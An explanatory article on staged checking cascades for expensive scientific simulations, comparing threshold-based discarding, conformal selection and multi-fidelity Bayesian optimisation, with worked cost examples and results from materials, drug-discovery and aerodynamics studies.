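# Multi-fidelity checking cascades for expensive scientific simulations

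## How a staged check of a scientific claim works

Scientists now use simulation to test many claims about matter, such as that a crystal is stable or that a wing has low drag, before anyone makes the object. The object and the property claimed for it together form a *candidate*. Generative models trained on known crystals or molecules have made new candidates easy to produce. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (Song, Law and Cheng, 2026) puts the number of proposed inorganic crystals in the millions, of which quantum calculations can assess only a fraction. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model agents that use such calculations as one of their tools.

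The usual approach is a *checking cascade*, a sequence of checks that require increasing amounts of computation. The result of each check determines which candidates go on to the next, a step called *promotion*. Materials scientists also call this a funnel. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) uses the term for searches that begin with fast property predictors and end in the laboratory. The most demanding computation in the cascade is the *costly check*, and its result serves as the reference answer. *Fidelity* is how closely a computation's result matches that answer. Higher fidelity usually requires more computation, which is why the cascade has stages.

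### What the simulators compute

Density functional theory (DFT) approximates the quantum mechanics of electrons. Given the positions of the atomic nuclei, a DFT program finds the electron density with the lowest energy, then uses it to calculate the total energy and the force on each atom. To evaluate a crystal, the program usually moves the atoms along those forces and recalculates until the forces vanish. This process is called relaxation, and Song and colleagues put one relaxation at about 100 CPU-hours (a CPU-hour, or core-hour, is one processor core working for an hour).

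Computing time varies widely around that figure. *UniField* (2026) reports about 0.8 CPU-hours for each calculation on a small molecule. *Autonomous thermodynamically informed database generation for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) reports 13.5 CPU-hours for an arrangement of 8 atoms and 70 for one of 16, so doubling the number of atoms took about five times the computing time. Computing time also depends on the property being calculated. In *Accelerating dynamic polarizability calculations of organic molecules using equivariant graph neural networks* (2026), the larger molecules took 194 CPU-hours each, 88% of it spent on the molecule's response to an oscillating electric field.

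Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move over time. At each step, the program computes the force on every atom and uses Newton's equations to update velocities and positions. A step typically covers a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, whereas biological processes can take milliseconds. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) attributes the heavy computation to this gap and to the work of calculating forces. Classical molecular dynamics calculates forces from a fixed formula. Even so, the widely used program GROMACS simulated about 108 nanoseconds a day for 28,944 atoms in *Kernel-Level Constant-Potential Molecular Dynamics in GROMACS* (2026), a rate at which one microsecond takes about nine days.

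Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the space around an object into cells and solves the equations of fluid motion across them to find the pressure and friction on the object's surface, and from those its lift and drag. The computing time depends mostly on how much of the turbulence the program resolves rather than replaces with an averaged model. Resolving the large eddies takes orders of magnitude more computing time than averaging them, according to *WAKESET* (2026). Even with averaging, a simulation can take from about 1.6 CPU-hours for a two-dimensional wing section in *Airfoil2Vec* (2026) to about 32,000 for a whole aircraft in *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM* (2024).

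### Rules, surrogates and simulators as stages

The stages that need the least computation are rule-based filters, which apply a fixed test without running a simulation. Crystal generators commonly use a very lenient filter that accepts a structure if no two atoms lie closer than 0.5 or 0.7 ångström and the electric charges can balance. Song and colleagues deliberately damaged known crystals by squeezing them, stretching them or swapping ions, and found that the two distance rules caught 1.6% and 3.2% of the damaged structures. Their own set of eight rules, which also bounds electrostatic energies and the number of distinct atomic sites, caught 87.9%. Checking 10,000 structures with these eight rules takes about ten minutes, while relaxing them all with DFT would take an estimated million CPU-hours.

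A *surrogate* is a learned model that predicts a simulation's output using a small fraction of the computation. Researchers run the simulator on a set of cases, fit a neural network to the results, and apply the network to new cases. For metal atoms on graphene flakes, *GQD-AdsNet* (2026) reports that a DFT calculation takes 320 CPU-hours and a prediction takes about 0.002 seconds on one core, a factor of more than 500 million. Surrogates can be much less accurate on cases unlike their training data. In *HiLiftAeroML*, Ashton, Clark and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates on simulated airflow over an airliner with its flaps out. The better one predicted surface pressure with an error of 4.5% on held-out cases similar to its training data, and 49% when the angles of attack were outside its training range.

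A *machine-learned potential* is a surrogate trained on quantum calculations. It predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them, so it can replace DFT in a relaxation or a molecular dynamics run. It is faster than DFT, but long simulations of large systems can still be slow. For a system of 108,964 atoms, *UBio-MolFM* (2026) estimates 4.2 seconds per force evaluation on one graphics processor (GPU) in a memory-saving mode. Simulating a nanosecond in femtosecond steps requires a million evaluations, which would take about seven weeks at that rate.

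Simulators also vary in accuracy and speed, and a rough, fast one can serve as a middle stage. Semi-empirical quantum methods, for example, replace the hardest parts of the calculation with fitted parameters. *Validation of Semi-Empirical xTB Methods for High-Throughput Screening of TADF Emitters* (2025) reports that one such method processed 747 light-emitting molecules in about 614 CPU-hours, and estimates that the DFT-based equivalent would take over 37,000.

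The order of rule, surrogate, simulator can vary. *Screening novel cathode materials from the Energy-GNoME database* (2025) first filters candidates by a learned model's confidence, then uses a machine-learned potential to test vibrations and battery voltage, and then applies rules of thumb before running DFT. One rule keeps only the 24 most common crystal symmetries, which cover two thirds of known inorganic crystals. If good candidates had the same mix of symmetries as known crystals, this rule alone would discard a third of them.

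### False passes and false rejections

A *false pass* is a candidate that a fast stage accepts but the slow check would reject. A *false rejection* is one that the fast stage rejects but the slow check would accept. Tightening a threshold reduces false passes but increases false rejections. Song and colleagues measured this trade-off for their rules using laboratory crystals and damaged copies, without DFT verdicts. On a larger test set, their loosest version kept 99.2% of the real crystals and caught 28.9% of the damaged ones, while the strictest kept 81.8% and caught 91.1%.

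Both errors occurred in a cascade that Parackal, Trybel and colleagues ran on crystals of two or three elements (*Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery*, 2026). The cascade tested whether each crystal was thermodynamically stable, meaning that no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. Stable compounds form a boundary called the convex hull, and researchers measure a candidate's distance above it in millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. The first stage was Wren, a surrogate whose input is only the elements and the symmetry pattern, without atomic positions. It scored all 39 billion candidates in 16,000 GPU-hours. The team dropped anything that Wren placed more than 100 meV per atom above the known hull and kept at most 5,000 candidates per combination of elements, which left 15.7 million. A machine-learned potential, MACE, then relaxed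 many trial versions of each, which took another 170,000 GPU-hours. The first stage used about 1.5 milliseconds of GPU time per candidate, and the second used about 39 seconds.

MACE placed 2,303 new crystals on or below the hull, and DFT confirmed 631 of them. The other 1,672 are strictly false passes, but all were within 25 meV per atom of the hull, and Parackal and colleagues count them as validated, given the accuracy of the methods. The number of false passes therefore depends heavily on where the threshold is set. With a sharp threshold, even a small, consistent bias in the low-fidelity stage can make most of its passes false. In a search for crystals that resist compression, Song and colleagues used a machine-learned potential that placed 140 generated candidates at or above the target of 400 gigapascals. They ran DFT on 260 of the candidates and found only one above 400. The DFT values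 were typically 94% of the predicted ones, and lowering the DFT threshold to 376 gigapascals corrected for the difference.

False rejections are harder to notice than false passes. The high-fidelity check routinely exposes false passes, but nobody looks at a rejected candidate again unless they run an extra check on it. Parackal and colleagues could identify one false rejection, ZrZnN₂, because an existing DFT database already listed it as stable. Wren had predicted that it was 164 meV per atom above the hull, so it never reached MACE.

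### What a cascade costs and what it loses

Suppose a cascade has $K$ stages, the last of which is the costly check. If $N_k$ candidates enter stage $k$ and checking one of them there costs $c_k$, the total cost is

$$C=\sum_{k=1}^{K}N_k\,c_k .$$

Call a claim true if the costly check would accept it. The share of true claims that survive to the costly check is

$$S=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}s_k ,\qquad s_k=P(\text{pass stage }k\mid\text{true, and reached stage }k).$$

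In this invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 claims are true. Stage 1 uses 0.001 core-hours per claim and passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Stage 2 uses 0.1 core-hours per claim and passes 80% of the true claims that reach it and 5% of the false ones. The final check uses 30 core-hours per claim, which is plausible for DFT on a small crystal.

| Stage | True claims entering | False claims entering | Core-hours per claim | Core-hours in total |
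|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Stage 2 | 900 | 9,900 | 0.1 | 1,080 |
| Costly check | 720 | 495 | 30 | 36,450 |

The cascade takes 37,630 core-hours. Running the full simulation on every claim would take 3,000,000, about eighty times as much. But the cascade rejects 280 true claims before they reach the full simulation, 100 at the first stage and 180 at the second. It also raises the proportion of claims that are true from one in a hundred at the start to nearly six in ten among those that reach the full simulation.

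Almost 97% of the compute still goes to the final check, so the earlier stages affect the total mainly through how many claims they pass on. Suppose a looser stage 1 passes 99% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and stage 2's rates stay fixed (an assumption, since stage 2 now receives a different mix). The final check then receives 792 true and 1,485 false claims, and the total rises to 71,479 core-hours. The 72 extra true claims take about 470 core-hours each, which is nine times the average of 52 in the tighter cascade but far below the 3,000 per true claim that checking everything would take. Whether the looser filter is worthwhile depends on the value of a missed discovery, which the formulas here don't give.

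The condition "and reached stage $k$" matters because multiplying pass rates measured on separate samples can give the wrong survival rate. Suppose the 90% and 80% came from two separate tests, each on a fresh sample of all true claims. Their product is 72%, but the real survival rate could be anywhere from 70%, if the two stages never lose the same claim, to 80%, if stage 2 would lose every claim that stage 1 loses. For false claims the range is proportionally much wider. Separate pass rates of 10% and 5% multiply to 0.5%, or 495 claims. If the two stages make the same mistakes, as many as 4,950 get through, and checking those takes 148,500 core-hours, about four times the total in the table. Two stages may share mistakes when both learned from the same data. Parackal and colleagues trained Wren on the Alexandria database, and some of MACE's training data came from there too.

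The cost formula also covers only running the cascade and leaves out the simulations needed to train a surrogate. The machine-learned potentials in *Autonomous thermodynamically informed database generation* needed roughly 350,000 CPU-hours of DFT, more than nine times the total in the worked example. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) reports 6.6 billion core-hours for a general-purpose data set. Computation on this scale makes sense when many searches share the resulting model, but it may not for one modest search.

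### The reference is a computation too

So far, "true" has meant only that the most computationally demanding check would confirm the claim, but that check can be wrong about nature. Parackal and colleagues give the typical error of common DFT formation energies as about 100 meV per atom, four times the margin that separated their 1,672 doubtful crystals from the hull. More accurate quantum methods exist, but they take more computation. In *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy* (2025), one calculation on a large cluster of water molecules took roughly 800 CPU-hours. Which method serves as the reference depends on the cascade. The review *Multi-fidelity learning in materials informatics* (2026) classes some kinds of DFT as high-fidelity, but also describes work in which DFT is the low-fidelity source and laboratory measurements are the reference.

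CFD is in the same position. Ashton and colleagues compared their simulated aircraft with wind-tunnel measurements and found good agreement on lift and drag, but the experiment covered only three angles of attack for the configuration whose total forces they checked. They caution that such checks do not show that the simulations are equally accurate for all 180 shapes they released.

The computed property may also be the wrong one to check, a problem that even a perfect DFT energy would not fix. For example, being on the convex hull is a common proxy for whether a material can exist. In published data that Song and colleagues examined, 35.6% of the crystals on the hull had vibrations that would make them distort spontaneously, while 41.7% of the entries recorded from experiments were only metastable, meaning that a lower-energy alternative exists.

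A cascade can therefore be no more reliable than its last stage, and for claims it discards early, it is only as reliable as its early stages. Researchers disagree about how much authority those early stages should have. In the worked example, they could discard claims outright, and they discarded 280 true ones. Other designs give them less authority. A low-fidelity score might instead inform an estimate that high-fidelity results then correct, only propose what to simulate next, or have no part in the search.

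## The case for letting cheap stages discard candidates

The first reason to let early stages discard candidates outright is the size of the pools that researchers want to search. Chemical suppliers now offer more than 70 billion made-to-order molecules, as Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues (2025) note in *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*. They searched 3.5 billion molecules with the help of docking, a fast simulation that fits a molecule into a protein's binding site and scores the fit. Docking took about seven seconds of processor time per molecule, so docking all 3.5 billion against one protein would have taken roughly 7 million core-hours.

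A team that can't dock every molecule has to leave most of them out. If it docks a random tenth, it can expect to find a tenth of the good ones. A filter only has to beat that, and one whose scores correlate even weakly with the docking scores should.

### Choosing the thresholds together

Woo, Qian and colleagues (2023) turned the choice of thresholds into an optimisation problem in *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines*. They first released the paper as a preprint in 2021, when researchers mostly set thresholds by intuition.

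The method begins with a *pilot*, a sample of candidates that go through every stage, including the compute-intensive check, regardless of score. From the pilot, the researchers estimate the joint distribution of the scores, meaning how often each combination of scores occurs. Woo and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions for this. Unlike separate pass rates, the joint distribution reflects any mistakes that the stages share.

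Let $y_k$ be a candidate's score at stage $k$ and $\lambda_k$ the threshold there. The number of candidates that enter stage $k$ is then

$$N_k=N_1\,P(y_1\ge\lambda_1,\dots,y_{k-1}\ge\lambda_{k-1}),$$

and the expected number of hits, meaning candidates that pass every stage including the costly check, is

$$H=N_1\,P(y_1\ge\lambda_1,\dots,y_K\ge\lambda_K).$$

Experts fix the last threshold in advance because it defines what counts as a hit. If the budget is fixed, an optimiser searches for the other thresholds that maximise $H$ while keeping the total computing time $C$ within it. It has to choose them together, since a looser threshold at one stage uses computing time that might be more useful at a later stage.

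If there is no fixed budget, the optimiser minimises a weighted mix of lost hits and cost:

$$\alpha\,(1-S)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{C}{K\,N_1\,c_{\max}}.$$

Here $S$ is the share of hits that survive to the end, and $c_{\max}$ is the compute required for the most compute-intensive check. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where only compute counts, to 1, where only lost hits count.

In effect, $\alpha$ sets how much computation the optimiser must save to justify missing a hit. Woo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cascade with four stages and 100,000 candidates, 100 of them hits. One check took 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 units of computation, depending on the stage. At $\alpha=0.5$, the optimiser here will give up a hit only if that saves more than 4 million units, equivalent to 4,000 final-stage checks. The threshold is 12 million units at $\alpha=0.75$ and about 1.3 million at $\alpha=0.25$.

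### How many hits the optimised thresholds lost

Woo and colleagues ran the simulation twice, with a correlation between scores at neighbouring stages of 0.8 in the first run and 0.5 in the second. Correlations were lower between stages further apart, so the first stage's correlation with the last was only 0.6 in the first run and 0.3 in the second. For comparison, they also tried promoting a fixed share of candidates at each stage. The table shows the savings in computation per hit found, compared with running the last stage on every candidate.

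| Promotion policy | Hits found (correlation 0.8) | Saving | Hits found (correlation 0.5) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, α = 0.75 | 100 | 80.27% | 99 | 27.44% |
| Optimised, α = 0.5 | 99 | 85.71% | 96 | 47.57% |
| Optimised, α = 0.25 | 96 | 88.62% | 86 | 66.79% |
| Top 75% at each stage | 100 | 51.03% | 93 | 47.67% |
| Top 50% at each stage | 98 | 84.08% | 69 | 77.39% |
| Top 25% at each stage | 78 | 96.75% | 28 | 90.94% |
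| Top 10% at each stage | 26 | 98.46% | 6 | 93.33% |

With strongly correlated stages, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.75 to 0.25 lost only four hits. The strongest evidence for discarding comes from a separate test with a fixed budget, in which the cascade found 97 of the 100 hits using 10% of the full computation. A random tenth of the pool would have contained about ten. When the stages were less correlated, the same three settings ($\alpha=0.75$, 0.5 and 0.25) lost more hits and required much more computation. At $\alpha=0.5$, the total rose from 14 million units to 50 million.

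The fixed shares of 10% and 25% did badly, but the 10% policy was unlikely to do well because promoting 10% at each of three stages leaves only 100 candidates for the final check, and they would have to be exactly the right 100. When correlation was strong, the 50% policy did nearly as well as the optimiser, finding 98 hits with 15.6 million units, compared with the optimiser's 99 hits with 14.1 million. The optimiser's main advantage was that it could determine how loose the thresholds should be, which someone using fixed shares has to guess.

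It had this knowledge because Woo and colleagues gave it the true joint distribution. A real pilot would have to estimate the distribution, which is hard when hits are rare. A pilot of 4% of this pool would contain about four hits. It would also use 4.4 million units, almost a third as many as the cascade uses at $\alpha=0.5$.

One test on real data did use a 4% pilot. It searched 104,733 sequences for long non-coding RNAs (RNA molecules that don't carry instructions for making proteins). With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the cascade found 48,402 of the 50,266 sequences that the most computationally intensive program would have accepted, and used 44% less computation. But nearly half of the sequences were hits, so the pilot contained about 2,000 of them, and the test is only weak evidence for how the cascade would perform when hits are rare. Unexpectedly, the cascade was also more accurate than the most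 intensive program alone, classifying 85.9% of the sequences correctly against the labels in the source database, compared with 84.4%, evidently because the early stages had removed some of that program's mistakes.

### Building the cheap stages out of DFT

Woo, Allam and colleagues extended this work to cases where only the compute-intensive check exists, in *Optimal high-throughput virtual screening pipeline for efficient selection of redox-active organic materials*. They looked for battery materials with a redox potential of at least 2.5 volts relative to lithium. Redox potential measures how strongly a molecule attracts electrons. The DFT calculation produces several intermediate quantities, such as the energies of particular electron orbitals. The team trained five surrogates to predict the final redox potential from the quantities available at each stage, so the calculation can stop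 partway if a molecule looks likely to fail. The correlation with DFT rose from 0.857 for the first surrogate, which used only simple features such as atom counts, to 0.993 for the last, which used all the intermediate quantities.

The savings in compute were modest. Finding every hit took 84.11% of the compute needed to run DFT on everything, and finding 80% of the hits took 58.62%. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the average number of hits found from 40.4 to 49.8 out of 52. The savings were limited mainly because 61.9% of the molecules were hits. Every hit needs a full DFT calculation at the end, so even a perfect filter would have needed at least about 61.9% of the full compute to find them all.

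When the team raised the target to 4.3 volts, only one of 21 test molecules met it. The cascade found that molecule using 18.78% of the computation a full screen would take, but a single molecule is weak evidence. In the main tests, the team also tested the surrogates on the same molecules it had trained them on, which probably made the cascade look better than it would on new ones. Woo and colleagues also warn that a badly estimated joint distribution can push the cascade over its computing budget, because more candidates than expected may pass the early stages. Their cascade then drops the lowest-scoring candidates until the rest fit the budget.

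### Limiting false passes with conformal selection

*Conformal selection* avoids estimating the joint distribution. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, designed it to keep the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false passes among promoted candidates, below a chosen limit $q$, such as 10%. It works with any surrogate, although a poor one will usually yield fewer promoted candidates.

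It also needs a pilot, this time of $n$ candidates that have costly-check results and that the surrogate did not train on. For each new candidate $j$, let $F_j$ be the number of pilot candidates that failed the costly check but whose surrogate score was at least as high as that of $j$. In a simple version of the method, the candidate's p-value is

$$p_j=\frac{1+F_j}{n+1}.$$

If the pool contains $m$ new candidates, then $m\,p_j$ roughly estimates how many failures in it score at least as high as candidate $j$. If $k$ candidates score that high, the estimated share of false passes among them is $m\,p_j/k$. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure promotes the longest list for which this estimated share is at most $q$.

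Suppose the pilot has 999 candidates, the pool has 10,000 and $q$ is 10%. If nine failed pilot candidates score above some cutoff, the p-value at that cutoff is 0.01, and about 100 failures in the pool should also score above it. The list can therefore end there only if it contains at least 1,000 candidates.

Jin and Candès prove that the limit holds if the pilot and the pool are exchangeable, which roughly means that only chance decided which candidates went into each. A random sample from the pool meets this condition. They also show why a surrogate with well-calibrated confidence is not enough. From a set of molecules in which 3% were active against HIV, they selected those that a standard method labelled active with 90% confidence. About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. The 90% was correct as an average over all the molecules, but the errors were concentrated among those that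 looked promising.

The limit $q$ applies to an average over repeated runs, so a single run can exceed it. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) treats this as a weakness of existing methods. Hao, Liao and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* to candidates that must meet several conditions at once, as most useful materials and drugs must.

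### Discarding billions of molecules before docking

Luttens and colleagues used a related method, class-wise conformal prediction. It limits a classifier's error rate within each class, so it covers both good molecules labelled as bad and bad molecules labelled as good. The team docked a million randomly chosen molecules, defined the best-scoring 1% as hits and trained classifiers to recognise them. To measure how many hits the classifiers discarded, they used a library of 235 million molecules for which they already had every docking score.

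In tests on two proteins, with error limits of 12% and 8%, the classifiers kept about a tenth of the library and 87% and 88% of the hits. Tightening the error limit to 1% left only 3.0 million and 2.6 million molecules, which included 80% and 64% of the 10,000 best-scoring ones.

A stricter error limit loses more good molecules, because the classifier then gives more molecules both labels, "hit" and "not a hit". Having both labels doesn't count as an error, but the workflow docks only the molecules whose sole label is "hit" and discards those with both. The error limit therefore doesn't limit how many good molecules the cascade loses.

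In the search of 3.5 billion molecules, the team docked 5 million per protein. Including training, this took about 12,800 core-hours per protein, or 1/568 of the computing time needed to dock everything. For one target, the dopamine receptor D₂, 49% of the docked molecules, or about 2.5 million, scored well enough to count as hits. The library should contain roughly 35 million such molecules, so the cascade probably discarded over 90% of the hits.

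It hardly mattered for this search, because the team wanted only a few dozen molecules to synthesise. Discarding candidates is much easier to defend when a search needs only some of the good ones, not all of them. Two of the 31 molecules the team tested bound to the receptor, a success rate similar to that of earlier screens of smaller libraries. Luttens and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of docking may now be partly limiting progress.

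### When the pilot does not resemble the pool

Threshold optimisation and conformal selection both rely on a pilot that resembles the pool. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) tested conformal selection with a pilot that didn't. They trained models to predict lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, and applied conformal selection, with $q$ at 20%, to molecules whose core structures did not appear in the training data. On average, 30.3% of the selected molecules were false passes when the pilot had familiar core structures, but the share was consistent with the 20% limit when the pilot had new ones. The models and the test molecules were the same in both cases, so the pilot explains the difference. This part of their study was exploratory and covered one property.

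Discarding the candidates that the model was least sure about, an obvious remedy, slightly lowered the hit rate in the same study. Picking the molecules with the best predictions gave 61.5% hits, and dropping the most uncertain 20% first gave 59.1%. The uncertainty score mostly reflected how much the values of similar training molecules varied and had little to do with how new a molecule was.

A pilot can also mislead by containing too many successes, as records of past experiments often do. Choi (2026) showed in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* that the share of passes that are false can then exceed the chosen limit $q$. If failures make up a share $p$ of the pilot and $r$ of the pool, and $q$ is smaller than $p$, that share can approach $rq/p$ in large samples. With 20% failures in the pilot and 80% in the pool, up to 40% of passes can be false under a 10% limit.

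The safest fix is to run the costly check on a random sample of the pool itself, but Choi shows that a small sample causes a different problem. With a sample of $n$ candidates, no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. If the pool has $m$ candidates and the limit on the average share of false passes is $q$, the procedure must therefore promote at least $m/(q(n+1))$ candidates or none. With a sample of 100 and a limit of 10%, the minimum is about a tenth of the pool. If only 1% of the pool are hits, at least 90% of such a list would be false passes, and the procedure can keep the average share below 10% only by returning nothing nearly nine times in ten.

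Even a perfect surrogate would need a pilot of about 900 candidates before the method could return a list containing every hit. At 30 core-hours per check, as in the previous section's worked example, the pilot would take 27,000 core-hours, compared with 37,630 for the cascade in that example.

Some searches also change their pool of candidates as they run. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind in which language models rewrite the better programs in a population and an evaluation function supplied by the user scores every new program. If a full evaluation is slow, the user can write the function as a cascade that runs a quick test first and gives a low score to any program that fails it.

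A pilot sample from the first generation of programs may not represent the fiftieth, and the same problem arises when a generator changes during training. False rejections also do more harm here than in a fixed library, because a program with a low score is unlikely to have descendants. The evaluation function may change too, and thresholds chosen for one version may not suit the next. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months working out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

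### Good candidates among the discards

Even with a perfect pilot, a limit on false passes does not limit false rejections. A stage that promotes one excellent candidate and discards all the others has no false passes. Jin and Candès point out that users can flip the sign of the outcomes, so that the method limits the share of good candidates among the discarded ones. When hits are rare, though, this share is tiny whatever the filter does. In the worked example, it would be only 1% even if a rule discarded every claim. The two early stages discarded 98,785 claims, of which 280 were true, or 0.28% of the discarded claims but 28% of the true ones.

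Woo and colleagues optimise the share of hits that survive the cascade, which is the quantity that matters, but it is hard to estimate precisely. If a pilot contains four hits and the chosen thresholds keep all four, the true survival rate could still be as low as 47% at 95% confidence, assuming nothing about the shape of the score distribution. A better estimate needs more hits with known results from the high-fidelity check, including some that the cascade would have discarded.

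## The case for combining cheap and costly results

A threshold reduces a score to a yes or a no. Parackal and colleagues applied a cut-off of 100 meV per atom to Wren's predictions, which treated a crystal at 101 meV the same as one at 500 and excluded the stable compound ZrZnN₂. DFT results on similar compounds might have shown that Wren's predictions were too high for this kind of compound, but the cascade had no way to use those results to re-evaluate a crystal it had already dropped.

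The alternative is to treat every result as evidence about what the high-fidelity check would give, and to revise the estimates for all candidates as results come in. *A multi-fidelity machine learning approach to high throughput materials screening* (Fare, Fenner and colleagues, 2022) argues for this over the conventional funnel. A funnel's designer has to fix the sequence of stages beforehand, and may put them in the wrong order or include one that adds no information. Fare and colleagues instead fit a statistical model that learns during the search how the methods' results are related.

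### A scale factor and a discrepancy

The standard model for this comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, who combined runs of a complex simulation with runs of simpler versions, using an oil reservoir as their example. For a candidate $x$, the model is

$$f_H(x)=\rho\,f_L(x)+\delta(x),$$

where $f_L$ is the cheap output, $f_H$ the costly output and $\rho$ a scale factor. The discrepancy $\delta$ is whatever the scaled cheap output gets wrong. The model treats $f_L$ and $\delta$ as independent *Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, usually one in which similar candidates tend to have similar outputs. Once it has some results, it gives an estimate for every other candidate and a variance, which is small close to known results and grows further away.

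Let $\sigma_L^2$ and $\sigma_\delta^2$ be the variances of $f_L(x)$ and $\delta(x)$ before any runs. The variance of the costly output is then $\rho^2\sigma_L^2+\sigma_\delta^2$. A cheap run on $x$ reveals $f_L(x)$ and leaves only $\sigma_\delta^2$. The fraction of the variance that remains is

$$\frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{\rho^2\sigma_L^2+\sigma_\delta^2}=1-r^2,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the cheap and costly outputs. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%.

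Suppose the faster source is a machine-learned potential, the slower one is DFT, and both give a crystal's energy above the hull. The scale factor is 1, the potential's values have a standard deviation of 100 meV per atom, and the discrepancy has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 meV per atom. Before either is run, the DFT value has a standard deviation of about 104 meV per atom. If the potential then gives 40 meV per atom, the estimate of the DFT value is 40 with a standard deviation of 30, which leaves a 9% chance that the crystal is on or below the hull, even though a cut-off of 25 meV per atom on the potential's value would have rejected it.

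Now suppose that a similar crystal has been run with both methods and that its DFT value was 50 meV below the potential's value. If the discrepancies of the two crystals have a correlation of 0.8, the expected discrepancy for the first crystal becomes −40 meV. Its estimate falls to zero, with a standard deviation of 18 meV, and the chance that it is stable rises to 50%, even though nobody has run DFT on it yet.

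*Week 6*, a set of lecture notes on multi-fidelity modelling, demonstrates the benefit of combining fidelities on a one-dimensional test function. A two-level model fitted to 12 low-fidelity and 6 high-fidelity evaluations reproduced the high-fidelity function almost exactly. A Gaussian process fitted to the 6 high-fidelity evaluations alone was much less accurate and gave poor uncertainty estimates.

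Engineers and materials scientists have used the model widely. In *Black-box calibration for complex systems simulation*, Forrester used it to correct a fast two-dimensional flow solver for aerodynamic design. *Multi-fidelity machine-learning with uncertainty quantification and Bayesian optimization for materials design* (Tran, Tranchida and colleagues, 2020) paired DFT with a machine-learned potential to map the stiffness of aluminium–niobium–titanium alloys and find the stiffest composition. The review *Multi-fidelity learning in materials informatics* describes a titanium alloy model that used 100 fast simulations and only 10 slow ones.

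All of these problems are small. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, and the review puts the practical limit at thousands of results. Neural networks can handle far more if each training example is labeled with its fidelity. The review reports that one machine-learned potential trained this way, on silicon and water, matched a model trained only on high-fidelity data while using about 10% as much high-fidelity data. However, the search methods below need reliable uncertainty estimates, which most neural networks do not provide.

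### Choosing the next run

*Bayesian optimisation* uses a model of this kind to decide what to evaluate next. Fare and colleagues use a rule with two steps, called targeted variance reduction. The first step picks a target, the candidate $x^*$ with the highest expected improvement at the top fidelity:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;f_H(x)-f_{\text{best}})\big].$$

Here $f_{\text{best}}$ is the best costly result so far for the property the team wants to maximise. A candidate can score well because its estimate is high or very uncertain.

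The second step picks the run. For every candidate $x'$ and every fidelity $\ell$, the program works out how much that run would reduce the variance $V$ of the costly output at the target, and divides by the cost $c_\ell$:

$$\frac{V(x^*)-V(x^*\mid \text{run }\ell\text{ on }x')}{c_\ell}.$$

It then does the run with the highest ratio. It can calculate the ratio in advance because the variance of a Gaussian process with fixed settings depends only on which runs have been done, not on their results.

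In the crystal example, suppose the potential takes 0.1 core-hours and DFT takes 30. Before either runs, the variance is 10,900 meV². The potential would remove 10,000 meV² of that, or 100,000 per core-hour. DFT would remove all of it, but only 363 per core-hour, so the potential goes first. Running the potential again on the same crystal would then remove nothing, while DFT would remove the remaining 900 meV², or 30 per core-hour. The program derives this funnel-like sequence from the estimated correlations and core-hours. If the potential had been uninformative, the program would have gone straight to DFT.

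Across three materials design problems, Fare and colleagues cut the cost of the search by a factor of about three on average, compared with other commonly used approaches.

*Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules* (McDonald, Koscher and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to batches of drug molecules and compares it directly with a funnel. The most expensive of its three fidelities was a dose–response measurement, which finds how much of a molecule it takes to block a protein. A test at a single concentration cost a fifth as much, and docking cost a hundredth as much. The task was to rediscover the strongest 2% of known inhibitors for each of five proteins, in pools of 358 to 2,530 molecules. Each round's budget was enough for dose–response measurements on 2% of the pool.

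The best method depended on the protein. For complement factor D, a protein of the immune system, the combined search found top molecules at a roughly 30% higher rate than the next-best method. For PARP1, a DNA-repair enzyme, the fidelities correlated strongly and the funnels did best. For a thyroid hormone receptor, the correlation was weak and the pool small, and a search that used only dose–response measurements was the most efficient. McDonald and colleagues conclude that combining helps most when the correlation is moderate and the molecules are diverse. Their comparison is weakened by the fact that they calculated the single-concentration results from the dose–response data with a standard formula, so this middle fidelity was probably less noisy than a real test would be.

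For factor D, after using 18% of the resources needed to measure every molecule, the combined search had found 70% of the top 1% but only 30% of the top 10%. This is because expected improvement favors candidates that might beat the current best over those that are merely good. The search therefore suits a team that wants a few excellent candidates, as discarding did in the docking search by Luttens and colleagues. A team that needs every stable crystal in a pool would need a different selection rule.

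### Estimating an average

Some questions are about a whole pool, such as the average drag of a set of wings or the share of a generator's crystals that would pass a DFT check. For these, a low-fidelity model can reduce the number of high-fidelity runs needed, without a Gaussian process. Its output serves as a *control variate*, a correlated quantity whose average is easier to measure.

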